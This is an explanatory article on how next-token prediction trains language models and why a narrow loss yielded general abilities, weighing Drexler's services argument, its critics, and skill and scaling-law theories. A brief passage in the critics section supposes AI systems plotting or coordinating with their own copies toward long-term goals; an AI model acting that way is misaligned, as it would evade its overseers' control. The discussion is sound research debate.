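# Next-token prediction: how a narrow training objective produced general capabilities

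## What next-token prediction is

A language model is a computer program that assigns probabilities to text. Next-token prediction is the usual way to train one. The program receives some text, assigns a probability to each possible next piece, called a token, and is then adjusted slightly to raise the probability of the token that came next. Developers repeat this over billions of tokens. The models behind chatbots such as ChatGPT are all first trained this way.

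### Tokens and probabilities

A token is a word, part of a word or a symbol, and each model has a fixed list of tokens called its vocabulary. Common words are in the vocabulary whole, but rarer words have to be split into several tokens. Williamson's lecture notes for mathematicians, *AI and humanity's long conversation* (2026), split the sentence "I've never tickled an echidna!" into ten tokens: I / 've / never / tick / led / an / ech / id / na / !.

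GPT-2, a model OpenAI presented in 2019, had a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. In *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*, Radford, Wu and colleagues describe building it by byte-pair encoding, which starts from the 256 possible bytes and repeatedly merges sequences that often occur together. Because the single bytes stay in the vocabulary, the model can take in any string, including misspellings and program code. Without restrictions, this method used separate vocabulary slots for "dog.", "dog!" and "dog?", so the team had to forbid merges between letters and punctuation.

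Any text is now a sequence of tokens t₁, t₂, …, tₙ, and the product rule of probability breaks the probability of the whole into a chain of next-token probabilities:

p(t₁, t₂, …, tₙ) = p(t₁) × p(t₂ | t₁) × p(t₃ | t₁, t₂) × … × p(tₙ | t₁, …, tₙ₋₁)

The vertical bar means "given". The rule is exact and requires no assumption about how language works. A program that assigns a probability to every possible next token therefore also implicitly assigns one to every possible document.

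The obvious way to get these probabilities is to count how often each word follows the previous two or three, as n-gram models did for decades. But even short sequences may never appear in the available text. When Williamson searched Google for the three words "tickled an echidna", it found no page that contained them. Bengio, Ducharme and colleagues (2003) calculated in *A Neural Probabilistic Language Model* that a full table for ten-word sequences, with a vocabulary of 100,000 words, would need about 10⁵⁰ entries.

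Their solution was a neural network, which calculates the probabilities from a manageable set of adjustable numbers (its parameters, or weights). Each word gets a short list of numbers, and words that people use in similar ways end up with similar lists. Training on a sentence about a cat walking in a bedroom therefore also raises the probability of a sentence about a dog running in a room, even if nobody has ever written the second one.

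### The prediction loss

Training needs a measure of how good the model's probabilities were. The standard measure is the prediction loss, or cross-entropy, which is the average negative log of the probability the model gave to the token that came next.

loss = −(1/n) × [log p(t₁) + log p(t₂ | t₁) + … + log p(tₙ | t₁, …, tₙ₋₁)]

The loss is measured in bits when the logarithm is base 2. Most software uses natural logarithms, which only rescales the numbers. Suppose that after "I've never tickled" a model gives the true next token, "an", a probability of 0.5. The loss on that token is −log₂ 0.5 = 1 bit, the uncertainty in one toss of a fair coin. If the model then gives the next true token, "ech", a probability of 0.01, the loss on it is −log₂ 0.01, or about 6.6 bits. The average over the two tokens is about 3.8 bits.

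Researchers often report the loss as perplexity, which is 2 raised to the loss in bits. Here the perplexity is about 14, so the model did as well on average as if it had faced 14 equally likely options each time.

Doubling the probability of the true token always lowers the loss by exactly one bit, whether from 0.01 to 0.02 or from 0.5 to 1. A model that gives the true token a probability of zero has an infinite loss, so it has to keep some probability on everything that might occur. Overconfidence also raises the loss. If two words each follow a context half the time, a model that gives each a probability of 0.5 has an average loss of 1 bit, while a model that gives them 0.9 and 0.1 averages about 1.7 bits.

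The loss is lowest when the model's probabilities match the real frequencies. Even then it isn't zero, because the text is partly unpredictable. As Williamson notes, a perfect model's loss equals the entropy of the text, the standard measure of that unpredictability.

### One training step

The GPT models are transformers, a type of neural network that turns each token in a context, such as "I've never tickled an", into a vector (a list of numbers, 1,600 of them in GPT-2) and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. The layers carry information from earlier positions in the text to later ones. The network then outputs a score for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function converts these scores to probabilities by raising *e* to the power of each score and dividing each result by the total, so that the probabilities are positive and add up to 1.

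The right answer, here "ech", is already in the text, so the program can compute the loss without anyone labeling the data. This is why the training text can be so large.

Then comes the update. Calculus gives the direction in which a small change to each weight would lower the loss, and the program moves every weight a little way in that direction:

new weight = old weight − learning rate × slope of the loss with respect to that weight

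Bengio and colleagues stated the same rule in 2003, with the sign reversed because they maximised the log-probability, and used a learning rate that began at 0.001. The rule pushes the true token's score up in proportion to 1 minus the probability the model gave it, and pushes every other token's score down in proportion to that token's probability. So "ech", at 0.01, gets a push of 0.99, while "an", at 0.5, gets a push of 0.5. If the model already gave the true token a probability near 1, the scores barely change.

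A transformer predicts the next token at every position of a passage in a single pass, basing each prediction only on the preceding tokens, so a passage of 1,000 tokens provides 1,000 training examples. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020), the paper that introduced GPT-3, lists a batch of 3.2 million tokens per update for its largest model and 300 billion tokens over the whole run, which works out to roughly 100,000 updates.

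Williamson reproduces samples from a much smaller transformer as it learned to imitate Shakespeare. After 200 training steps, the output was close to random letters. After 1,000, it included English words and a speech heading for Coriolanus. After 2,400, it was a passable but senseless imitation.

### Generation

During pure next-token training, a model only assigns probabilities to text that already exists. To generate new text, a user supplies a context, called the prompt, and a program draws one token at random according to the model's probabilities. The program adds that token to the end of the context, runs the model again on the longer text, and repeats the process. The model's weights stay fixed during generation.

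Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, ran this loop by hand in 1948, using books instead of a model. According to Williamson, Shannon opened a book at a random page, read until he found the last word he had written down, and copied the word after it. One result began "THE HEAD AND IN FRONTAL ATTACK ON AN ENGLISH WRITER". Each pair of neighbouring words is plausible English, but the whole makes no sense because each word was chosen using only the one before it. GPT-3 could use up to 2,048 tokens of context.

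During training, the model predicts each token from the original text, so a bad prediction adds to the loss but doesn't change the input for the next one. When the model generates text, an odd token becomes part of the input for everything after it. The model also has to generate tokens one at a time, with a full pass through the network for each. Williamson gives this as the reason companies charge more for output tokens than for input tokens.

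The same feedback can also help. A chain of thought is the intermediate steps a model writes out before its answer. Those steps become part of its context, so the probabilities for the answer depend on them.

### Pretraining, base models and post-training

Everything described so far happens in pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict the next token on a large corpus. A model that has only been pretrained is called a base model. Williamson suggests, as an imperfect analogy, thinking of a base model as a slightly lossy compression of the internet, about as likely to insult, lie or produce gibberish as the part of the internet it was trained on. Given a question, it produces a likely continuation, which may not be an answer.

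Post-training is all the training that follows pretraining. It can use examples of good responses, human preferences between responses, or reinforcement learning, which trains the model to earn a reward for the result instead of to predict the next token. Chatbots are post-trained models, and the leading laboratories keep many details of the process secret. The distinction matters for any claim about what prediction produces by itself, because a chatbot's behavior reflects both stages. Williamson credits post-training with turning a raw predictor into something that writes code that often compiles. Base models are still useful, though. Brown and colleagues ran all their tests of GPT-3, including translation and arithmetic, on the model without post-training.

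### From Shannon to GPT-3

In *Prediction and Entropy of Printed English* (1951), Shannon had a person guess an unfamiliar passage letter by letter. The subject got 89 of 129 letters right (69 per cent), and the errors fell mostly at the beginnings of words and syllables. From tests with 100 letters of context, Shannon estimated the entropy of English at between 0.6 and 1.3 bits per letter, against almost 4.8 for a random string of letters and spaces. These figures are shaky because he used a single subject, as Ren, Takahashi and Tanaka-Ishii point out in *Entropy Rate Estimation for English via a Large Cognitive Experiment* (2019). He also wanted only to measure the language, and did not train a model. Others had tried neural networks on text before 2003, when Bengio and colleagues made the approach work at a larger scale, with up to 14 million words of news. The best n-gram model's perplexity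 (lower is better) was about 24 per cent above that of their best system on one corpus and about 8 per cent above it on another. OpenAI later applied next-token prediction to transformers. Radford, Narasimhan and colleagues presented the first GPT in *Improving Language Understanding by Generative Pre-Training* (2018). It still needed further training on labelled examples for each task, and with that training it set new records on 9 of 12 benchmarks. GPT-2 and GPT-3 were larger models with the same objective and basic design.

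| Model | Year | Parameters | Training text |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT | 2018 | about 100 million | over 7,000 unpublished books |
| GPT-2 | 2019 | 1.5 billion | about 8 million web documents (40 GB) |
| GPT-3 | 2020 | 175 billion | 300 billion tokens from web pages, books and Wikipedia |

The figure for the first GPT's size is rounded and comes from Brown and colleagues. The GPT-2 paper gives 117 million parameters for a model of the same size, but OpenAI later said its original counts were wrong.

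Developers also partly determine the frequencies that a model learns to match, because they choose its training text. For GPT-2, they collected web pages that users of the forum site Reddit had linked to, keeping only links that had earned at least three points from other users. For GPT-3, they filtered 45 terabytes of raw web text down to 570 gigabytes and sampled some sources more heavily than others, so the model went through Wikipedia more than three times but trained on less than half of the filtered web text.

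### The puzzle

OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) announced that GPT-2 "was trained simply to predict the next word", yet could do some reading comprehension, translation, summarization and question answering with no training specific to those tasks. The results were rudimentary, but the translation was still surprising because the team had filtered the corpus to keep only English. According to Brown and colleagues, about 10 megabytes of French remained in the 40-gigabyte corpus.

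GPT-3 could also unscramble words, do three-digit arithmetic and use a made-up word correctly after one definition. It often did these tasks from a few examples in the prompt, with no change to its weights, which is called in-context learning. Later models built on the same kind of pretraining write working software and speak as personas, which are characters with their own opinions and aims.

Before GPT-2, people expected a narrow training objective to produce narrow capabilities. Radford and colleagues described the machine-learning systems of their day as "narrow experts" and suspected that the cause was training on single tasks with data from single domains. GPT-2's data came from all over the web, but it was still trained on a single task, predicting the next token. The loss for that task is an average of logarithms. It has no term for translation, working code or goals, and it counts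 a comma in the same way as the answer to a sum.

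## The claim that training for a narrow task keeps a system narrow

The expectation that narrow training gives narrow abilities had usually been right. In *Ngo's view on alignment difficulty*, Richard Ngo starts by observing that AI systems had met several "grand challenges", such as chess, with far less generality than people had thought necessary. A chess program could beat the world champion without being able to do anything else.

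Eric Drexler, a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, gave an argument for this expectation in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), published a month before GPT-2 appeared. He expected very capable AI to take the form of a large collection of services, and disputed the assumption that it must be a single agent with goals of its own. Each service would do one kind of job, such as translating text or steering a car, and together they could do almost anything. Part of his case was that training a system intensively for one job keeps it from becoming good at others.

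### Drexler's argument

In section 8 of his report, Drexler argued that for some tasks, stronger optimization makes an AI system narrower and so less dangerous, though many people assumed the opposite. Optimizing anything for a purpose rules out most of its possible designs. A competitive racing car, for example, can't carry a load of passengers. By the same reasoning, he argued, "an efficient text-translation system will never plan a vehicle path".

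This is because an ability to plan routes would take up memory, computing time and training effort that a translator could use for translation. A process that takes these demands into account will therefore leave route planning out. Drexler wrote later in the report that the optimized parts of an AI development system "will have no spare time to daydream about world domination".

The claim depends largely on the word "efficient", since a wasteful translator might well be able to plan routes. Drexler therefore required the objective to be bounded in space, time and scope, so that the system gets no reward for distant or later effects. The objective also has to penalize the system for the resources it uses and for its off-task effects, such as side effects that matter to people but that nobody asked for. He called these "natural conditions for AI services", and added that developers could set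 the penalty for computing above its real price to limit a system's planning and modelling.

In section 9 Drexler added that a system can't use information that is missing from both its training and its inputs. For example, nobody could work out a Wikipedia article from a knowledge of physics that included no language. Because neural networks are opaque, the edges of a system's abilities may be fuzzy, but he held that abilities far from its task would be "reliably absent". His examples again included vehicle guidance in a translation system.

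Drexler devoted a section to the point that a system with a narrow job can have broad knowledge, and his main example was again translation. Google had trained its translation network on tens of millions of sentence pairs. A single network that its researchers trained on 12 language pairs did nearly as well as the best single-pair networks, with no more parameters than one of them. Sentences with the same meaning ended up close together in the network's internal representations, whatever the language. Drexler thought that later translation systems might draw on knowledge of history, molecular biology and mathematics, but would still only translate.

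### Three senses of "narrow"

People use "narrow" for at least three properties of a system, and the argument applies to only some of them. A system has a narrow loss if its training objective is one short formula that stays the same whatever the data. It has a narrow corpus if its training data come from one restricted source. It has a bounded task if its role in use is limited in space, time and scope, as the roles of Drexler's services are.

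Four systems show that a system can have one of these properties without the others. The first is AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned board games by playing against itself. The others are a neural translation system like Google's, a language model trained only on written records of chess games, and a language model trained on web text, such as GPT-3.

| System | Loss | Training data | Role in use |
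|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero | Narrow: one formula scores its predictions of moves and results | Narrow: its own games | Bounded: choose a move |
| Translation system | Narrow: prediction loss on the translated sentence | Mixed: only sentence pairs, but on many subjects | Bounded: translate the text supplied |
| Chess-text model | Narrow: prediction loss | Narrow: game records | Bounded: continue a game |
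| Web-text model | Narrow: prediction loss | Broad: almost anything people write about | Open: whatever the prompt calls for |

All four systems have a narrow loss, so the loss alone can't explain why the web-text model is so much more general than AlphaZero. Translation systems like this one learn mainly by predicting each token of the translation from the source sentence and the translated tokens so far, which is next-token prediction with an extra input. So Drexler's favourite example of a safely narrow system has almost the same loss as GPT-3, the apparent counterexample to his claim. The chess-text and web-text models have exactly the same loss, and researchers have tested how much the corpus matters by holding the loss fixed and changing the data.

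GPT-3 is therefore a straightforward counterexample to the claim that a narrow loss gives a narrow system. Drexler made a different claim, about bounded tasks, and whether GPT-3 counts against it depends on whether pretraining is a bounded task.

### Pretraining against the conditions

Pretraining easily meets the conditions on space and time. The loss depends only on the probabilities the model gives to the tokens of an existing passage, so nothing that happens elsewhere or afterward changes it. Training can shape what the network computes at one position to help it predict later tokens, but only within the model's context.

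Scope is harder to judge, partly because Drexler used the word loosely. Elsewhere in his report he described ordinary software objectives as limited in purpose, "scope of action", resources and permitted side effects. Pretraining is limited in its scope of action, because the model only outputs a probability for each token in its vocabulary, but it has hardly any limit in subject matter. Its training passages include recipes, proofs, program code and driving directions, and a reader who can plan the route will predict the directions better than one who can't.

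The argument stops working for web text. It rules out abilities that use resources without helping with the task, as passenger seats add useless weight to a racing car. But it is difficult to name an ability people use in writing that would be no help at all in predicting what they write. Route planning is irrelevant to an efficient translator, but it helps a model predict web text, at least to the extent that routes come up in the text.

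The prediction loss has no term for resource use, although developers do limit the model's size and the computing time they spend on it. Those limits exclude abilities that lower the loss too little for the capacity they use, but they add no penalty for being general.

The loss has no term for off-task effects either. One could say that pretraining meets this condition trivially, because the model's predictions affect only its own weights, or that it fails the condition, because nothing discourages abilities that a later user might use for another purpose. Drexler had in mind systems at work in the world, and his wording doesn't settle which reading is right.

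The argument from information, that a system's abilities depend on the information it receives, is better supported. GPT-2's rudimentary French is consistent with it, since the filter on its training corpus missed some French text. But a corpus drawn from the whole web leaves out so little that this limit barely narrows what a system can learn.

GPT-3 doesn't refute Drexler's conditional claim, because pretraining on web text isn't bounded in the way his argument requires. But it does count against his belief that useful AI systems would naturally meet the conditions, since OpenAI got a system that could do many jobs by training it on text about almost any subject.

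### The counterexample from evolution

Natural selection was already a well-known case of a simple criterion producing a general intelligence. It favours traits that lead to more surviving offspring. Our ancestors did no algebra or rocket design while their brains were evolving, so selection could not have favoured those skills directly, yet it produced a species that has both. In the analogy with machine learning, fitness corresponds to the loss, the genome to the weights, and a generation very roughly to a training update.

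Ngo has often used this comparison. In *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services* (2019), his reply to Drexler, he noted that humans are the only example of general intelligence so far. He thought this was a reason to expect general AI to resemble us, especially if progress comes more from semi-random search with a lot of computing power, as in evolution, than from principled design. According to the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, he later spent a year of a PhD on the analogy between AI development and human evolution. He has also cited GPT-2, GPT-3 and the human species as examples of cognitive skills carrying over to new tasks.

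The analogy does refute the simplest version of the narrowness claim. If optimizing for a single quantity always produced a narrow system, humans couldn't do algebra. The analogy also shows that penalizing resource use doesn't guarantee narrowness. The human brain uses roughly a fifth of the body's energy at rest, but our ancestors' general abilities survived because their benefits outweighed this heavy demand.

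The analogy is much weaker against Drexler's own claim, because reproduction isn't a bounded task. It takes a large part of a lifetime, in surroundings full of rivals and predators, and almost anything an animal does can affect it. Drexler included a table of differences between evolved and engineered systems. Organisms need general life skills and learn from their own experience, while an engineered system needs to do its job, and its developers can pool data from many sources and copy the result. Scott Alexander's *Book Review* (2019) of the report argues that evolution had to fit running, lifting and fighting into one body, but engineers could build a car, a crane and a gun. Evolution also had to put writing, inventing and planning into one mind, and Alexander saw no reason for engineers to do the same. Engineers now have a reason, because a single language model can learn all three from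 the same text.

Drexler still thought the accidental emergence of troublesome agents "must be a real concern", because evolutionary pressure had once before turned lesser cognitive systems into powerful agents.

The comparison with pretraining has two problems. Natural selection had no examples of intelligence to copy, whereas web text was written by people who could already reason, translate and write code. A language model's breadth may come from their abilities. Selection also works on genes, which build a brain that does most of its learning during its lifetime, while pretraining sets the model's weights directly.

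Selection for fitness also produced beetles, oak trees and bacteria. It led to algebra in one lineage out of millions. A single simple criterion can give very different results, then, depending on the surroundings and the starting point, much as the prediction loss gives one kind of model from chess records and another from the web. (Whether a system ends up aiming at the criterion that shaped it is a separate question.)

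### Drexler's reassessment

In 2023 Drexler reviewed his report in light of GPT-4 and similar models. He thought its abstract picture of AI development still fitted the facts quite well, but acknowledged that the technology was very different from anything he had anticipated. He had envisioned specialized systems providing specialized services, whereas one general technology could now translate, summarize, hold conversations, answer medical questions and write code.

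Drexler concluded that general abilities can make a system easier to specialize. A developer who wants a tool for medical questions can adapt a general model with some further training or just a prompt. The specialized version can then be cheaper and more reliable.

The later account still gives the system a bounded role, but for a different reason. In the 2019 argument, the translator sticks to translation because it has no other abilities, whereas in the later account the system has other abilities and the prompt or extra training keeps it to its job. That is a weaker guarantee, because a different prompt may bring out those abilities. Drexler described the task focus of language models as flawed, though still bounded.

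On section 8, he observed that language models do face pressure to become smaller and more efficient, but that greater capability also increases demand, total resource use and unexpected consequences. On section 9, he wrote only that current applications were consistent with the picture. That assessment seems too generous. People now translate with models that can also suggest a route across town, so vehicle guidance is no longer a good example of an ability that a translation system will "reliably" lack. He conceded more on a related argument, that general systems would be more complex than collections of services. He wrote that single models with such broad abilities had undercut this argument significantly, though not decisively.

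### Replies from critics

Ngo raised an early objection in *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services*. He argued that people use most of the same mental faculties for most of what they do, and that if many AI services also need similar faculties, combining them in one system should be more efficient. It would be better still if that system could learn new tasks quickly, as people do, without retraining, but he thought it would then no longer be a service in Drexler's sense. GPT-3's in-context learning, which arrived the following year, was an early and limited version of this ability to learn without retraining.

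Ngo also doubted that anyone could divide difficult work into separate services. While writing his reply, he had to keep in mind and continually revise an overall impression of Drexler's ideas, so he couldn't see how one service would understand the ideas and another write the essay. But he didn't predict language models either. He found it plausible that deep learning would keep succeeding wherever data were plentiful without learning to reason in general. For instance, it might learn from court documents to imitate lawyers well enough to replace most of them, without understanding law as they do.

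The economics became clearer once large models existed. *Updating Drexler's CAIS model*, a critique written more than four years after the report (CAIS stands for "comprehensive AI services"), argues that Drexler neglected foundation models, which are trained once on general data and then adapted to many uses. In its invented example, automating any one task from scratch costs $1 trillion, but a developer can instead spend $999 billion on a general model and $1 billion adapting it to each task. The two approaches cost the same for one task. For ten tasks, separate systems cost $10 trillion, while the general model and its adaptations cost $1.009 trillion.

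According to the same critique, Drexler's cost argument can apply after training. Large general models are expensive to run, so companies have a reason to compress an adapted model as far as they can while it still does its job acceptably. They could probably compress a translation model a great deal, but an automated chief executive might need all the generality it could get. On this view, efficiency still favors narrow systems, but only after someone has paid to train a general one.

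Alexander raised a more basic difficulty in his *Book Review*. Some jobs, such as planning a defence against nuclear attack, have few past examples to learn from, and people do them with common sense drawn from thousands of other subjects. By Alexander's account, Drexler agreed that AI systems for such jobs would need a fairly complete model of the world and the ability to reason across many fields and learn as they work, but he still called these systems services. If so, the word "service" describes only what people use a system for and doesn't indicate how narrow its abilities are.

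In the comments on *Updating Drexler's CAIS model*, two participants disagreed about GPT-4. One argued that it was strong evidence against Drexler, who had depicted a world of modular products. The field instead had three big laboratories with three big models, they said, and every copy of a model had the same memories and largely the same values. The other agreed that GPT-4 was highly general and not very modular, but called it "just a bounded service" because it didn't plot or coordinate with its copies to achieve long-term goals. The first replied that this had more to do with business strategy than with the underlying nature of the model. If that is right, GPT-4 was bounded because of how OpenAI sold it, and the company could change that without changing how it pretrains its models.

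## How one loss comes to demand many skills

The prediction loss has no term for arithmetic or translation, but a model that can multiply and translate will predict web text better than one that can't. A little algebra shows that the need for these skills comes from the text rather than the loss formula.

### What the formula leaves to the data

Take a single context. Let p be the true probability of each possible next token, meaning how often that token follows the context in the whole body of writing that the training text comes from. Let q be the model's probability. The expected loss is the average of −log q, weighted by p. Since −log q equals −log p + log(p/q), the loss splits into two parts:

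−Σ p log q = −Σ p log p + Σ p log(p/q)

The first term on the right is the entropy of the data, which no model can change. The second is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the model's probabilities are from the true ones. It is never negative, and it is zero only if q equals p for every token. Averaging over contexts extends this result to a whole corpus, where the expected loss is the entropy plus the divergence.

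For example, if two words are equally likely to come next and a model gives them probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, its average loss is 1.7 bits. Entropy accounts for 1 bit of that loss, and further training can remove only the other 0.7.

The best possible predictor is therefore p itself. For chess records, p is how often players make each move after a given opening. For web text, it reflects everything that affects what people write next, including the facts they know and the sums they do. The formula is the same in both cases and doesn't specify what a model learns.

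The entropy also falls as the model sees more of the preceding text, as Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026) note in *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*. Williamson gives an example from a geometry textbook, in which the next token of a proof is the name of a point. A mathematician who sees only that paragraph can guess that a point comes next, but not which one. With the previous page and some geometry, they can be almost certain. Williamson concludes that a system very good at next-token prediction must have some sort of understanding. The identity supports a weaker claim, that the model must predict the right point about as reliably as a geometer would, however it does so.

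### The cost of not knowing arithmetic

Suppose a passage reads "37 times 48 is" and the answer, 1776, comes next. If a model can predict only that a four-digit number will follow, and spreads its probability evenly over the 9,000 candidates, its loss on the answer is log₂ 9,000, about 13.1 bits. (If the number is split into several tokens, their losses add up to the same total.) A model that can multiply has almost no loss on the answer. Because the question determines the answer, nearly all of the first model's 13.1 bits are divergence, the part of the loss that better prediction can remove.

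A model can also lower its loss by learning parts of multiplication before it has the whole method. Since 7 times 8 is 56, the answer must end in 6, which leaves 900 candidates and a loss of 9.8 bits. Rounding to 40 times 50 suggests a number somewhat below 2,000. If the model also narrows the range to 1,500–1,999, only 50 candidates remain, and the loss is 5.6 bits.

If a line like this occurs once per million tokens, knowing arithmetic lowers the average loss by 13.1 divided by a million, or about 0.000013 bits per token. That is too small to notice on a graph of the loss, but over a training run of 300 billion tokens, like GPT-3's, it adds up to almost 4 million bits across 300,000 such lines.

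A model could instead memorize the 8,100 products of two two-digit numbers, but memorizing gets harder with larger numbers. *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (Michaud, Liu and colleagues, 2023) uses the example "2534 + 7261 =". There are 81 million ordered pairs of four-digit numbers, and few of these additions will appear in the training text, so a model does better to learn a method of addition.

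### Tasks that occur in ordinary text

Radford and colleagues made a more general version of this argument in the GPT-2 paper. A conventional translation system learns the probability of an output given an input. A general system also needs to know which task to do, but a single string of text can express the task, the input and the output. Such strings occur naturally on the web, as when a writer quotes a French sentence and then gives the English. The loss on the English words is part of the total prediction loss, so a predictor that reached the lowest possible total would also have the lowest possible loss on the translation. Radford and colleagues left open whether training could get close to that minimum in practice.

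In *Intuitions on language models*, a talk he gave while at OpenAI, Wei described next-word prediction on a large corpus as "massively multi-task learning". To predict "Baku" after "The capital of Azerbaijan is", a model needs to have learned that fact. To predict "good" at the end of a film review, it needs to infer the reviewer's opinion. If Iroh goes into the kitchen to make tea and Zuko stands next to him, the model needs to track Zuko's location to predict which room he then leaves. Many of the millions of tasks correspond much less clearly to a single skill, such as predicting the comma after "Biden married Neilia Hunter" in a Wikipedia article.

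### Prediction as compression

The bits in these calculations also correspond to the size of a computer file. A method called arithmetic coding can turn any next-token predictor into a program that compresses text without losing information. It works as follows:

1. The program starts with the interval from 0 to 1 and divides it among the possible first tokens in proportion to their probabilities.
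2. It keeps the part that belongs to the actual token, divides that part among the possible second tokens, and continues to the end of the text.
3. The width of the final interval is the product of all the probabilities. The program stores a binary number that identifies this interval, which takes about −log₂ of the width in bits.

That length is the model's total loss on the text. Someone with the same model can repeat the divisions and recover every token. The multiplication line above takes up 13 fewer bits with a model that can do arithmetic.

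In *Language Modeling Is Compression* (2023), Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues tried this on data that a language model had not trained on. They used Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter DeepMind model trained on websites, books and code. The test data included a gigabyte of greyscale image patches and a gigabyte of recorded speech, both cut into 2,048-byte pieces. According to the abstract, Chinchilla reduced the images to 43.4 per cent of their original size and the speech to 16.4 per cent, but the results table gives 48.0 and 21.0 per cent. Both sets of figures are better than those for the specialized formats, PNG for images (58.5 per cent) and FLAC for speech (30.3 per cent).

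Chinchilla's weights stayed fixed, so it had to pick up the patterns in each piece from that piece's earlier bytes. The result is good evidence that training on text can produce a general ability to find patterns, but not that the model knew anything about pictures. Small transformers trained only on Wikipedia made the image and speech data larger instead of compressing it. This comparison doesn't show that Chinchilla's broader corpus made the difference, because Chinchilla also had more than 20,000 times as many parameters as the largest of the small models.

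The figures also exclude the size of the model. If its weights count as part of the compressed file, Chinchilla turns one gigabyte of data into about 140 gigabytes. It would need to compress terabytes before it saved any space.

### Why common skills should come first

A model with limited size and training can't learn everything that would lower its loss. Michaud and colleagues proposed that a network's abilities consist of many separate skills, or "quanta", each of which it has either learned or not. The most widely useful skills lower the average loss the most. A well-trained network should learn those first, and a larger one should learn more of the less widely useful skills as well.

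They also assumed that the frequencies follow a power law, so that the k-th most common skill comes up with a probability pₖ proportional to k^−(α+1), where α is a positive number. If every skill saves the same number of bits each time it comes up, a model with the first n skills still pays for all the others:

excess loss ∝ pₙ₊₁ + pₙ₊₂ + … ∝ n^−α

If each skill also takes up the same number of parameters, n is proportional to the model's size N, and the excess loss falls as N^(−α). For data, if a model needs τ examples to learn a skill, it learns only the skills that come up at least τ times in its corpus. The k-th skill comes up about D × pₖ times in a corpus of D examples, so the excess loss falls as D^(−α/(α+1)).

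If τ were 10,000, a figure invented for illustration, a skill that comes up once per million tokens would require 10 billion tokens of text. One that comes up once per billion would require 10 trillion, over 30 times as many as GPT-3 was trained on.

Michaud and colleagues first tested the idea on an artificial dataset of 500 tasks. In each task, a network had to decide whether three particular bits out of 100 contained an odd or even number of ones. The loss on each task stayed level and then dropped suddenly, generally earlier for more common tasks. The average loss across all tasks fell smoothly. But the team had built the dataset out of separate tasks, so the test shows only that the mechanism is possible.

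Their evidence from real language is weaker. They took 10,000 tokens that a small model in the open Pythia series predicted well, and grouped those that affected its weights in similar ways. One group involved continuing a sequence of numbers. The theory predicted that group size would fall with rank at a slope of −1.08. They measured −1.24, with an uncertainty of at least 0.2. On most tokens, the loss dropped at several model sizes instead of just one. They suggested that most tokens depend on several skills, but acknowledged that a smooth process might be a simpler explanation.

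Later studies also differ on how suddenly models learn. Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2025), in *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training*, separated the loss by groups of similar examples and found frequent breakthroughs that the smooth average had hidden. *Quiet Feature Learning in Algorithmic Tasks* (2025) describes models that gradually build internal features before they suddenly master a task, so a jump in performance doesn't mean the learning was sudden. *Neural Scaling Laws Rooted in the Data Distribution* (2024) presents a theory in which networks learn skills gradually and in parallel.

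The order in which a network learns skills matters more here than how suddenly it learns them, and frequency only partly explains that order. In *Physics of Skill Learning*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained a network on two unrelated tasks, one ten times rarer than the other. The rare task took only about twice as long to learn. They traced this to the training algorithm. Widely used optimizers rescale their updates, so once the network has learned the common task, the rare one gets nearly full-sized steps.

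Minniti, Kulanthaivelu and Sproat (2026), in *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units*, extended the theory to include how difficult each skill is. On their account, the time a network takes to learn a skill is proportional to the skill's difficulty, given what the network already knows, divided by its frequency. For example, computing x⁸ directly is hard, but a network that can already square numbers only has to do so three times. When they trained a network on 64 equally difficult tasks, it did tend to learn the more common ones first (a rank correlation of −0.80 between frequency and learning time).

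The best evidence from full-sized language models comes from *What Do Language Models Learn and When?* (Liu, Sun and colleagues, 2026). They tested saved copies of models with 410 million to 13 billion parameters on 91 simple tasks, and recorded when each model first reached a fixed accuracy. The models learned the tasks in a similar order, with an average rank correlation of 0.81. Copying came first, and translation and multi-step arithmetic came much later. Of 76 cases that combined simpler tasks, such as turning a verb into its "-ing" form and then capitalizing it, 54 emerged no earlier than their parts. The agreement between models fell substantially when each was measured against its own best score. The researchers also didn't measure how often the training text called for each skill, so their results support a common order but don't show that frequency causes it.

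### Scaling laws

Developers had observed a regular relationship between size and loss before anyone had a theory of skills. In 2020 Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI found that the loss of language models fell smoothly as they increased model size, training data and computing power. Scaling laws of this kind usually take the form

L(N, D) = L∞ + A × N^−α + B × D^−β

where N is the number of parameters, D is the amount of training data, and A, B, α and β are constants that researchers fit to measured losses. L∞ is the entropy of the text. The other two terms are therefore an empirical formula for the divergence, the only part of the loss that a developer can reduce.

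The exponents are small. Kaplan and colleagues measured 0.076 for parameters, so a model with ten times as many parameters has about 84 per cent of the original loss, provided it doesn't run short of data. In 2022 Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind revised the advice on dividing a computing budget, recommending more training text for a model of a given size. The laws became reliable enough for planning. According to Wei, OpenAI could predict GPT-4's next-word performance from models that used as little as a ten-thousandth of the computing power.

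The quantization model is one explanation of these scaling laws. In its original form, parameters and data separately limit the number of skills a model can learn. *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) combines the two limits, so that a larger model helps less when there is little new text to learn from.

Cagnetta and colleagues derived the exponent for data without mentioning skills at all. They started from two measurements of the text:

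- The correlation between tokens n positions apart falls as n^−β. (This β is unrelated to the one in the scaling law above.)
- The entropy of the next token, given the previous n tokens, approaches its final value as n^−γ.

In a corpus of P tokens, random noise in the measured correlations is about P^(−1/2). A model can detect only correlations stronger than this noise, which limits it to distances up to about P^(1/(2β)). More text therefore lets the model use tokens from further back. The entropy at the maximum usable distance sets the model's loss, so the excess loss falls as P^(−γ/(2β)).

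This prediction has no adjustable constants, and it closely matched the losses of transformers the team trained on Wikipedia articles and on short stories generated by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. It applies only to models limited by data, and it assumes that they quickly learn to use the context within reach. But it shows that a smooth power law can't by itself confirm the theory of skills. Cagnetta and colleagues also cite experiments in which such laws appeared for random walks on graphs, though the data contained no explicit power law.

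### How well loss predicts performance

Lower loss usually goes with better performance across a wide range of tasks, but it's a poor guide to performance on any particular one. In the multiplication example, learning arithmetic might take a model from no correct answers to nearly all of them while changing its average loss by 0.000013 bits. Two models could easily have the same loss even though only one of them can multiply.

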